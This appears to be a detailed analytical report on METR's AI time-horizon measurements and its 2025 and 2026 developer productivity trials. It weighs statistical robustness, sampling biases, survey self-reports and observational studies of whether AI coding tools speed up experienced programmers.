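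His point about the sample is valid, but it mainly undermines the claim that a horizon of a given length equals that many hours of a typical programmer's work. If METR's baseliners were all twice as fast as typical programmers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler, a user of the forum LessWrong, put numbers on this on 29 November 2026. METR treats the human time for each task as if it knew it exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, let those times vary instead, to reflect the small number of attempts, the failures and the guesses, and then recalculated everything that depends on them. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves moved much more:

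- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one baseliner and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

With an error of that last kind, a model listed at 12 hours could have a horizon of about five hours or about 28. The re-analysis is a forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so it needs an independent check. But the code is public, and the result agrees with METR's earlier argument about shared errors.

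The doubling time could still be off if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger baseliners. The human times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for short tasks. METR's estimates of the newest models' horizons would also be too short, and true growth would be faster than its trend line shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

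Witkin raises another possible distortion, which would work in the opposite direction. METR says that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the task families in the horizon study and found 11 with public solutions and another 10 in which the tasks were public but the solutions were not. Any of these may have been in AI models' training data. If newer models have memorized more of them, memorization explains part of the increase in their time horizons. Witkin does not show that this happened, and the fact that a solution is public does not prove that a model learned it, but better estimates of human times would not rule it out.

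### Few tasks and many possible curves

Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) argues that too few tasks decide the result. When a model has a horizon of a few hours, the tasks near that length largely determine the estimate, and the hundreds of runs on shorter tasks add little. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (2025) mentions Goel's critique and says that METR's test "only covers 14 samples". That figure is wrong for the whole suite, which then had 170 tasks, but plausible for the tasks that separated the best models of 2025.

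Running the models more often does not solve this. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, all of a model's runs at a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they did 83% of the time. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so eight runs at one task provide much less information than single runs at eight tasks. Goel's worry is therefore justified for any individual model near the top of the suite, as Becker's remark about a single task confirms. TH1.1 included more long tasks, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

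A commenter under Goel's post argued that the exponential trend is not a by-product of METR's logistic curve, because many other curves fit the relationship between task length and success reasonably well and produce the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curves support this.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four statistical models to the TH1.1 data, each assuming a different path for how time horizons grow. All four predicted the results about equally well and gave similar estimates of past horizons, but their forecasts differed greatly.

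Changing the curve fitted to each AI model cannot answer Moss's objection, which is that four possible paths for the trend run close together through the existing points and separate only afterwards. The best reply is that the horizon did grow roughly exponentially, whichever path it was on. But his result means that the data do not favour a straight continuation of the line over the other paths.

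Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten. METR had already conceded a weakness in these figures in January, saying they had been "kind of an afterthought". Its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a *shorter* 80% horizon.

### Order, growth and hours

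The most reliable conclusion people draw from the chart is the order of the models, except where models are close together. The order stays the same under any rule that rates tasks as harder when they take humans longer, whether the relationship is linear or has a flat stretch. Errors in human times also tend to shift the models' horizons in the same direction. Anyone who accepts METR's tasks as a test of programming should accept that Claude Opus 4.6 is better at them than GPT-4. But it is often impossible to tell from their horizons whether one leading model is better than another released two months later.

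The claim that time horizons double at least every seven months has passed a fair test, because METR published that rate before most of the recent models existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the original rate, the best model a year later should have had a horizon of a little over three hours, but even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She had allowed for faster growth, with a median forecast of 24 hours. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was half that, although she did not take that estimate literally. By May, METR was reporting a horizon of at least 16 hours.

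Growth has probably been faster than the 2025 paper found, but how much faster is less certain. The estimates of 89 days, 131 days and 3.6 months come from short periods. They also depend on the mix of tasks and on how long the tasks take humans, which METR has mostly had to estimate for the longer tasks. "Three to five months" is a fair summary of the recent doubling time, but the data aren't precise enough to support a forecast that needs it to be exactly three.

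The hour figures are the weakest of the three. They could be wrong by a factor of two or more because of the baseliners alone, and by even more near the top of a suite. A 16-hour horizon places a model far above one with a one-hour horizon, but it is poor evidence that an employer could give the model two days of a particular programmer's work.

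## Why did AI tools slow experienced developers in the 2025 trial?

The developers in METR's trial used AI tools from early 2025, mainly Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues think the slowdown had several causes, many of them specific to experts working on large projects they already know well.

### How the trial worked

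METR looked for participants through its professional networks, Reddit forums and GitHub. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and METR narrowed them down to about 20 with long experience of their project. The final results cover 16 developers. METR excluded three others, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating.

The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and developers had made 1,500 changes to the project they worked on. METR paid them $150 an hour.

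Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR asked them to break up any that would take more than about two hours. One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences, because it counted the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on it. AI was allowed on 136 of the completed tasks and forbidden on 110.

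On the AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. On the others, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They worked on the tasks in any order and submitted each finished piece of code for the project's usual review, typically by another developer. They reported the time they spent before and after review, and usually recorded their screens. METR supplied Cursor subscriptions to the 13 developers who needed them and gave everyone basic training on a 30-minute call.

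In the recordings METR analysed, developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet on about four fifths of the AI-allowed tasks. They did most of the work in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus.

### From task times to 19%

The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also slightly harder. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for these tasks, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

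log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time the task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Developers made their forecasts before the randomization, so the treatment couldn't influence this measure of difficulty. Because the equation uses logarithms, the model assumes that AI changes the time for a 20-minute task and a two-hour task by the same percentage, e^β − 1. The 19% result corresponds to a β of about 0.174, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it.

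METR gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%. Everyone who made a forecast expected a change in the other direction:

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, before their tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

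The outside experts had read a detailed description of the trial and the projects, and METR offered them more money for more accurate forecasts.

When Becker and colleagues ranked the AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks separately from quickest to slowest, the AI-allowed tasks took longer at nearly every rank, so a few very slow tasks do not explain the result. They estimated that three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but the individual estimates are rough because each developer completed only about 15 tasks.

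The result also survived several changes to the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Time taken from screen recordings | 25%, compared with 24% from developers' reports on the same tasks |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Only developers who finished every task they had committed to | 21% |
| Without 25 early tasks randomized by a different method | 20% |
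| Extreme assumptions about 27 tasks still unreviewed at the end | 14% or 23% |

These checks make it unlikely that a quirk of the analysis produced the slowdown. But they all use the same developers and largely the same tasks, so they do little to rule out chance.

### Where the time went

METR had people label what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. After discarding recordings with technical faults, cheating or large discrepancies in the reported time, it had 84 hours covering 74 tasks. When allowed to use AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often.

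Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting took about 4%. Together, they would take about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, not counting time spent prompting or idle. The shares may differ for long tasks, because the labellers started with the shortest recordings.

### The likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and judged five likely, six unlikely and ten unclear. They warned against relying on any one piece of this evidence, since the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

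One of the five likely causes is over-optimism. Developers who were allowed to use AI could have avoided the slowdown by ignoring the tools, but they kept using them, probably because they thought they were saving time. Over-optimism can explain why they put up with unhelpful tools. The other four causes address why the tools were unhelpful.

Of those four, the developers' familiarity with the work has the best support. For the second half of the tasks, developers rated in advance their experience with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps in managing code) for the first time thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said of specialized code that its maintainer knows well, "there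 is no way agent mode can do better than me."

The evidence that the projects' size and complexity contributed to the slowdown comes mostly from developers' comments. One said that the AI made odd changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove, and that it introduced as many errors as it fixed. Becker and colleagues also cite studies of smaller projects, such as a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues in which AI gave programmers a 56% speedup in building a basic web server. But unlike METR's developers, Peng's programmers weren't working on code they knew well from years of maintaining it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of project size.

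The AI tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results even for the suggestions they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and did the work without it. All the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, 56% often made major changes, and 75% read every line. To save time overall, the accepted code had to save more time than the failed attempts wasted, which is harder when the developer could have written the code quickly and the project has strict rules about style, tests and documentation.

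The last likely cause is that the AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place. Another explained that an odd-looking line might have to stay because it handled old data the AI had never seen. These details are hard to put in a prompt, and an experienced developer may think of them only when the AI gets something wrong.

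### Did the developers need more practice?

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, argued within days that the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve for these tools is. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial. The one developer with over 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work faster with AI.

That developer's result is weaker evidence than it first appeared. After METR published the paper online, a second developer said they had answered the survey incorrectly and had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. AI slowed this developer down. According to Becker and colleagues, including both developers in the most experienced group lowers its estimated speedup from roughly 25% to roughly zero.

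Developers also showed no clear improvement during their first 50 hours of use, and leaving out up to eight of each developer's first AI-allowed tasks made little difference. Nate Rush, who led the study with Becker, added in replies published by Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools. He also said that the outside experts had expected large savings despite knowing how little experience the participants had. METR had told the experts that 25% of participants had used Cursor before, but that figure was preliminary, and the final one was 44%.

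Rush pointed out that a trial with very experienced AI users could overstate how much time the tools save, because heavy use might have made those developers worse at programming without AI. But he accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial provides little evidence about those skills. So the learning-curve objection is weak for a developer's first few weeks with Cursor, but remains unanswered for longer periods.

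Willison agreed with Rush that picking a single explanation would be a shallow reading of the paper, but admitted that he was picking one anyway: the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects.

### Is a trial of 16 people too small?

Recht (2025), a computer scientist, objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial because it has no control group and all 16 developers receive both treatments. He also thinks the error bars are made up.

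The complaint that the trial lacked a control group does not identify a serious problem. METR randomized which tasks allowed AI and compared each developer's AI-allowed work largely with that developer's other work, which limits the effect of skill differences between developers. The error bars are more open to criticism, because 246 tasks from 16 people provide less information than single tasks from 246 people. If AI suits one developer's way of working, it probably helps on many of that developer's tasks.

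Becker and colleagues tried methods that allow for this. Two that group the tasks by developer gave similar intervals, and one that repeatedly resampled the developers and then their tasks gave somewhat wider ones. An interval that starts at +2% needs to widen only slightly to include zero. The evidence that these 16 people were slower is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming, and the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. METR did not choose the developers at random, so none of these methods can make them a representative sample of experienced programmers.

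Developers could also have skewed the comparison by doing the no-AI tasks when they had the most energy, which would have made AI look worse than it was. None reported doing this, but METR did not observe their whole working day and could not rule it out.

### Were these the right tasks and the right people?

The developers described the tasks as normal work, but from "the small end" of what they usually did. The trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. It is unclear which way this biased the result, because AI is usually well suited to short, well-defined tasks, but so are experts, who may not need its help.

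Developers also dropped 24 tasks on purpose, most often because they proved too difficult. This could distort the result if developers dropped tasks because AI was not allowed. They told METR that this was not the reason, and METR's review of the dropped tasks found no link to whether AI was allowed.

Recruitment is a more worrying source of bias. Developers who rely heavily on AI had a reason to decline a study that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. Nobody raised this concern while METR was recruiting, but one participant later said it made them unlikely to join another such trial. Becker and colleagues listed the problem among their unclear factors, and it became the main obstacle to METR's follow-up experiment. In the 2025 trial, it may have excluded the developers who would have gained most from AI, but it does not change the tools' effect on those who took part.

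METR paid developers by the hour, which gave them no financial reason to hurry. This would bias the comparison only if they worked at a more relaxed pace on AI-allowed tasks, for instance by reading something else while the model worked. That is possible, since the recordings show more idle time on those tasks. METR considered paying a bonus for each finished task but feared that developers would split tasks up or lower their standards, and it expected hourly pay to have little effect on how they worked.

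### What completion time leaves out

METR measured time because the usual measures of output are easy to inflate. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code, saved changes or submissions for review, and found increases of 14% to 51%. But AI can produce longer code that does the same job, and developers can split one submission into several. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, also distinguishes the volume of output from productivity in the strict sense.

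A fixed list of tasks reduces this problem, though developers still had some freedom over how much to do for each one. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.16). If they were using AI to do more thorough work, taking longer might not mean they were less productive. In that case, we would expect a larger slowdown among developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks, but theirs was smaller. Becker and colleagues also found no sign of a difference in the quality of the submitted code. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review with AI and nine without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

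Completion time also doesn't measure how tiring the work is. Some developers found programming with AI less effortful, although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor. Some of them may have wrongly believed it made them faster, and others may have been willing to take a little longer if the work was easier. That could be a reasonable choice for a volunteer who maintains a project at weekends, even if an employer who pays by the hour might not want it.

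### Slower, and unable to tell

The trial supports the claim that AI slowed these developers down, and it gives stronger support to the claim that they did not notice. METR recognized this when it chose a title for its chart. The developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, but even the lower end of the interval for the slowdown is a 2% increase in time, 22 percentage points away from what they believed.

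It is less clear why experts would misjudge this. The developers seem to have known roughly how long their tasks took, since the times they reported produced almost the same slowdown as the screen recordings. They misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. In his podcast interview with Becker, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, McKenzie suggested that programmers lose track of time when they are absorbed in their work. That probably happens, but it does not fit the trial very well.

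No developer could directly observe whether AI had slowed them down, because nobody did the same task twice. Completion times also vary so much that a person would struggle to detect a 19% difference across 15 tasks. The developers could reasonably have said they did not know whether AI had helped, but on average they reported that it had saved them substantial time.

In the interview, Becker preferred to call self-reports of speedup "unreliable" rather than systematically too optimistic, because the sample was so small.

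The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, so they were not poor judges of their work in general. They also had some idea of where AI would be useful. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers predicted that AI would save a third of the time or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. Asking programmers which tasks AI helps with may therefore be more informative than asking how much time it saves them.

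## Do AI tools still slow experienced developers?

AI tools probably save most experienced developers some time now, but nobody knows how much. To find out, METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, a month after publishing the 19% slowdown. METR (2026) reported the results on 24 February 2026 and explained why it did not trust them.

### The second experiment

METR kept the basic design of the first trial. This time 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). Ten had been in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. It paid $50 an hour instead of $150. The tools had changed too. During 2025 many open-source developers started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can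 work through a task while the developer does something else.

When the ten returning developers could use AI, their tasks took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference or slowed developers down slightly.

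In April, *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) warned that people were sharing the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The bigger problem with that reading is that the result comes from ten people. Even ignoring the interval, the arithmetic is also wrong, because 18% less time per task means about 22% more tasks per hour.

The evidence that the effect has changed since the first trial is somewhat stronger than the evidence for a speedup. Treating the two trials as independent, a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the gap between +19% and −18% at a little over two standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the +19% covers all 16 original developers and the −18% covers only those who returned.

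The new recruits gained less, which is odd because METR had deliberately added some small, new projects, where Becker and colleagues had thought AI more likely to help. But the two groups' confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise.

### Why METR distrusts the figures

METR's main problem was recruitment bias, which was already a possible weakness of the first trial. More developers now refused to do half their tasks without AI, and the lower pay probably made this worse.

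In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would save five minutes on each of eight tasks and 80 minutes on each of the other two, cutting the total from 1,000 minutes to 800, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the two tasks with the largest savings out of the study, METR measures only the other eight, which take 800 minutes without AI and 760 with it. The measured saving is then 5%, even though the randomization worked perfectly.

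This argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will help with. They misjudged the overall effect in the first trial, but their predictions about individual tasks were somewhat informative, so AI would probably have helped more with the tasks they held back than with the ones they submitted.

Unfinished tasks are a separate problem because they bias the comparison after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up mainly on hard tasks, the remaining AI-forbidden tasks are easier than the AI-allowed ones, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

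Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for 50 minutes while the developer does something else. The task takes an hour by the clock but only 10 minutes of the developer's attention. Some participants told METR they struggled to report their time for this reason. Others said the finished work sometimes differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

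METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase since early 2025. METR is bolder in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, where it writes that the data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration". Acceleration is plausible, but the evidence for it comes partly from METR's conversations with participants, and the first trial gave good reason to be careful with those.

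### How much could the missing tasks matter?

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for signs that AI helped some tasks and developers much more than others. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

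TFD then estimated a speedup of 20% in a rough scenario where half the tasks and developers were missing from the sample and the missing ones resembled its high end. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and did not offer the result as a best guess.

These estimates come without margins of error, and TFD picked the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a bigger difference. The threshold also favours long tasks, since nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute task. The highest of several dozen noisy estimates will also be high partly through luck.

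Still, the exercise gives a rough idea of how different the missing work would have to be. If half of all tasks are missing, the missing tasks are as long as the others, and AI saves 6% of the time on the tasks METR saw, then AI would have to save 94% on the missing tasks to halve the total time. Going from 20 hours to two, as in the developer's complaint, is a 90% saving, so such tasks may exist. It is much harder to believe that they make up half of anyone's work, and METR thought that selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers. The true speedup could plausibly be several times the measured one, but a doubling of speed would need far more extreme selection than METR described.

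### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, PhD students and founders. It asked how much more value they produced with AI, whereas most earlier surveys had asked about speed. METR published the results in May.

The difference matters because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code, both before and after adopting AI. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a piece of code takes five, so the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 pieces of code a day. With AI, each takes one hour, so the engineer produces 4 of each.

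Doing the new day's work without AI would take 24 hours, so the engineer could truthfully report being three times as fast. But without AI, the engineer would never have written that much code. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code, that value rises from about 1.8 to 4, a factor of 2.2. On the old day's work, AI would save only 3.2 hours out of eight, a speedup of 1.67. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. One example might be an interactive dashboard for a report that nobody will reread.

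METR asked about value in three ways. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* quotes all of them:

- If your team had to replace you with people just like you who had no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- "What fraction of the value you currently deliver could you produce" without AI tools?

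The median answers implied that AI multiplied the value of people's work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher than for value, but was surprised by the gaps between answers to the value questions. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they could produce half as much without it, yet the answers to those two questions differed noticeably.

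METR acknowledges that such answers prove little. It found participants through GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own employees, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff have estimated speedups of up to 12 times in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

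In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent thought that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. That answer is especially doubtful because most of the first trial took place then, and its participants thought they were about 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were actually about 0.84 times as fast. They overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the 2026 respondents did the same, a reported doubling would be a real gain of about a third, and a reported 1.4 would be no gain. The error may have changed since the trial, and it may be different for value than for time, but the survey can't show that it shrank.

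### Counting output instead of time

Company records don't rely on developers' memories or require anyone to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year. Productivity was measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to the project.

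The company narrowly met its goal. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. They don't seem to have done this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

It is less clear how much of this was due to AI, because other things at the company also changed. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started using AI, give factors of about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither is clearly distinguishable from no effect. They think these methods understate a gain that builds up over time. They also consider the company an unusually favourable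 case, with unlimited AI budgets and strong encouragement from its leadership, and treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. This fits Willison's argument that the tools take a long time to learn, which the first trial could not test beyond the first weeks. But AI models improved during the same nine months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models.

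In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study far more people, over 100,000 developers on GitHub, and follow the code through to release. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Because people may start using a new tool just as a busy project begins, the researchers also matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check.

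Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% when developers used autocomplete, by 140% when they also used interactive agents, and by 180% when they added autonomous agents. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases rose by only 30%.

The 180% and 30% figures cover different tools. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. But the pattern is just as strong for interactive agents alone, which increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

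### Why more code need not mean more software

Besides writing code, a software team has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it. When AI speeds up the writing, work piles up at the next stage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. As AI reviewers took over much of the work, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

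Demirer and colleagues describe the bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 for AI's output and human effort, which is low. To see what that implies, take an invented case with a single stage, where code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight:

output = (½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If C doubles and H stays at 1, output rises by 21%. However large C becomes, output never rises by more than 26%. Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, because after that the humans limit output.

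With an elasticity of 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), the same doubling would raise output by 41%, and an eightfold increase in code would almost triple it. METR (2026) used models of this type to ask how much an eightfold increase in code would raise research output. The answer depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows well for research.

The constraint can also ease if developers use the time they save to do more reviewing, or if companies give the reviewing to AI, as this one did. The effect on quality is uncertain. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. But according to the Financial Times, a report on 22,000 developers by the software platform Faros found that incidents tripled compared with a period of low AI use.

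Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Perhaps the additional apps aren't very good, or people haven't found them yet. Counting releases also misses some gains, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. And the data leave out software that companies build for internal use, which is a large part of what programmers do.

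### What is left of the 19%

The first trial's slowdown remains a reasonable estimate for its developers using the tools of early 2025, but it is out of date for current tools. No later evidence in this report reproduces it, and the second experiment suggests a speedup, despite problems that probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

There is no good replacement for the number. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists the survey, observational studies and economic modelling, but no new developer trial, and METR does not appear to have published one since. It has considered shorter, better-paid experiments and experiments with the same fixed tasks for everyone. It could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part.

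Work on old projects like those in the first trial may still benefit least from AI. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. The best guess for an expert maintaining an old and complicated project is a modest time saving, and the only randomized evidence for it is the 18% saving among ten people.

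## How can an AI pass hour-long tests and still not save an expert time?

Tasks in METR's developer trial took longer with AI. This is surprising because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning it could finish half of hour-long tasks by itself. The trial's tasks took two hours on average, so the model should have been able to do some of the work. Either the trial understates what AI could do, or benchmarks and users' anecdotes overstate it, or both are accurate for different kinds of work.

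The trial would understate AI's abilities if the developers got less out of the tools than they could have. Becker and colleagues note that their developers had the models generate relatively little text, and that better prompts, better scaffolds or a model trained on the project might have produced a speedup. If so, a well-equipped agent should have been able to finish the trial's tasks to the projects' standards with little help.

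If benchmarks overstate what agents can do, agents should pass automatic tests on those same tasks and still leave the developer with a lot to fix. Becker and colleagues treat the slowdown as some evidence for this. Anecdotes can mislead too, since the developers in the trial were wrong about whether AI had helped them.

Both measurements may also be sound, and people may be comparing them carelessly. Becker (2025) argues roughly this in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, saying that we have to look at what each measurement rewards to understand both results. If so, AI should save a newcomer to a project time on the same tasks where it saves the maintainer none.

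METR has evidence on three differences between its test tasks and everyday programming: how well the person knows the code, how messy the work is, and who judges the result.

### What the maintainer already knows

METR uses "context" to mean knowledge that isn't in the task description and that experienced employees have but outside experts mostly lack. A maintainer fixing a bug may remember a similar one and know which file to open and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's baseliners started each task with no prior familiarity, and METR designed most of its test tasks to need little context.

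Work on a real project needs much more, as METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers illustrates. METR used five issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from one of its own repositories and split one of them in two. It has times from both groups for four of the resulting six tasks:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 |
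| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |

METR's range of 5 to 18 times comes from these four comparisons. The lowest ratio is probably an underestimate, because the contractor's code for issue 8 still needed changes before METR could use it. But the contractor on issue 9 had a slightly different version of the task.

If a newcomer takes six times as long as a maintainer, a one-hour horizon corresponds to tasks that take the maintainer ten minutes, because METR measures horizons in newcomers' time. At a ratio of 18, those tasks would take the maintainer just over three minutes. At the ratio of six, a maintainer's two-hour task would count as 12 hours on METR's scale. With the slope from the earlier worked example (β = 0.7), a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 8% of such tasks, compared with 33% if they counted as two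 hours.

A fixed ratio may exaggerate the problem for longer tasks, though. The contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers on all four tasks, including the one that took a maintainer 20 minutes. The extra time looks more like a roughly constant amount spent learning unfamiliar code than a multiple of the task's length.

METR's timings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects, hint at the same thing. Four fixes that the benchmark's annotators expected to take under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took the contractors two to three hours. If a newcomer needs about 80 extra minutes whatever the task, a task that takes the maintainer two hours would take the newcomer three hours and 20 minutes, and the model would complete about 23% of tasks that long. There are too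 few timings to choose between the two accounts.

The AI models knew the tools and techniques that the project used, which the contractors had to look up, but the models struggled with the larger context of the code. The simplest job for a maintainer was writing comments in ten Python files, which took less than five minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted it about 30 times in total and never fully succeeded.

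Context also affects how often the AI must succeed to be worth using. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution, and contractors took eight. Suppose you let the AI try first, review its work, and do the task yourself if it failed. You save time only if the AI's success rate is higher than the review time divided by the time you would need to do the task. That threshold is 70% (3.5/5) for a maintainer with a five-minute task and about 10% (8/81) for the contractor who needs 81 minutes.

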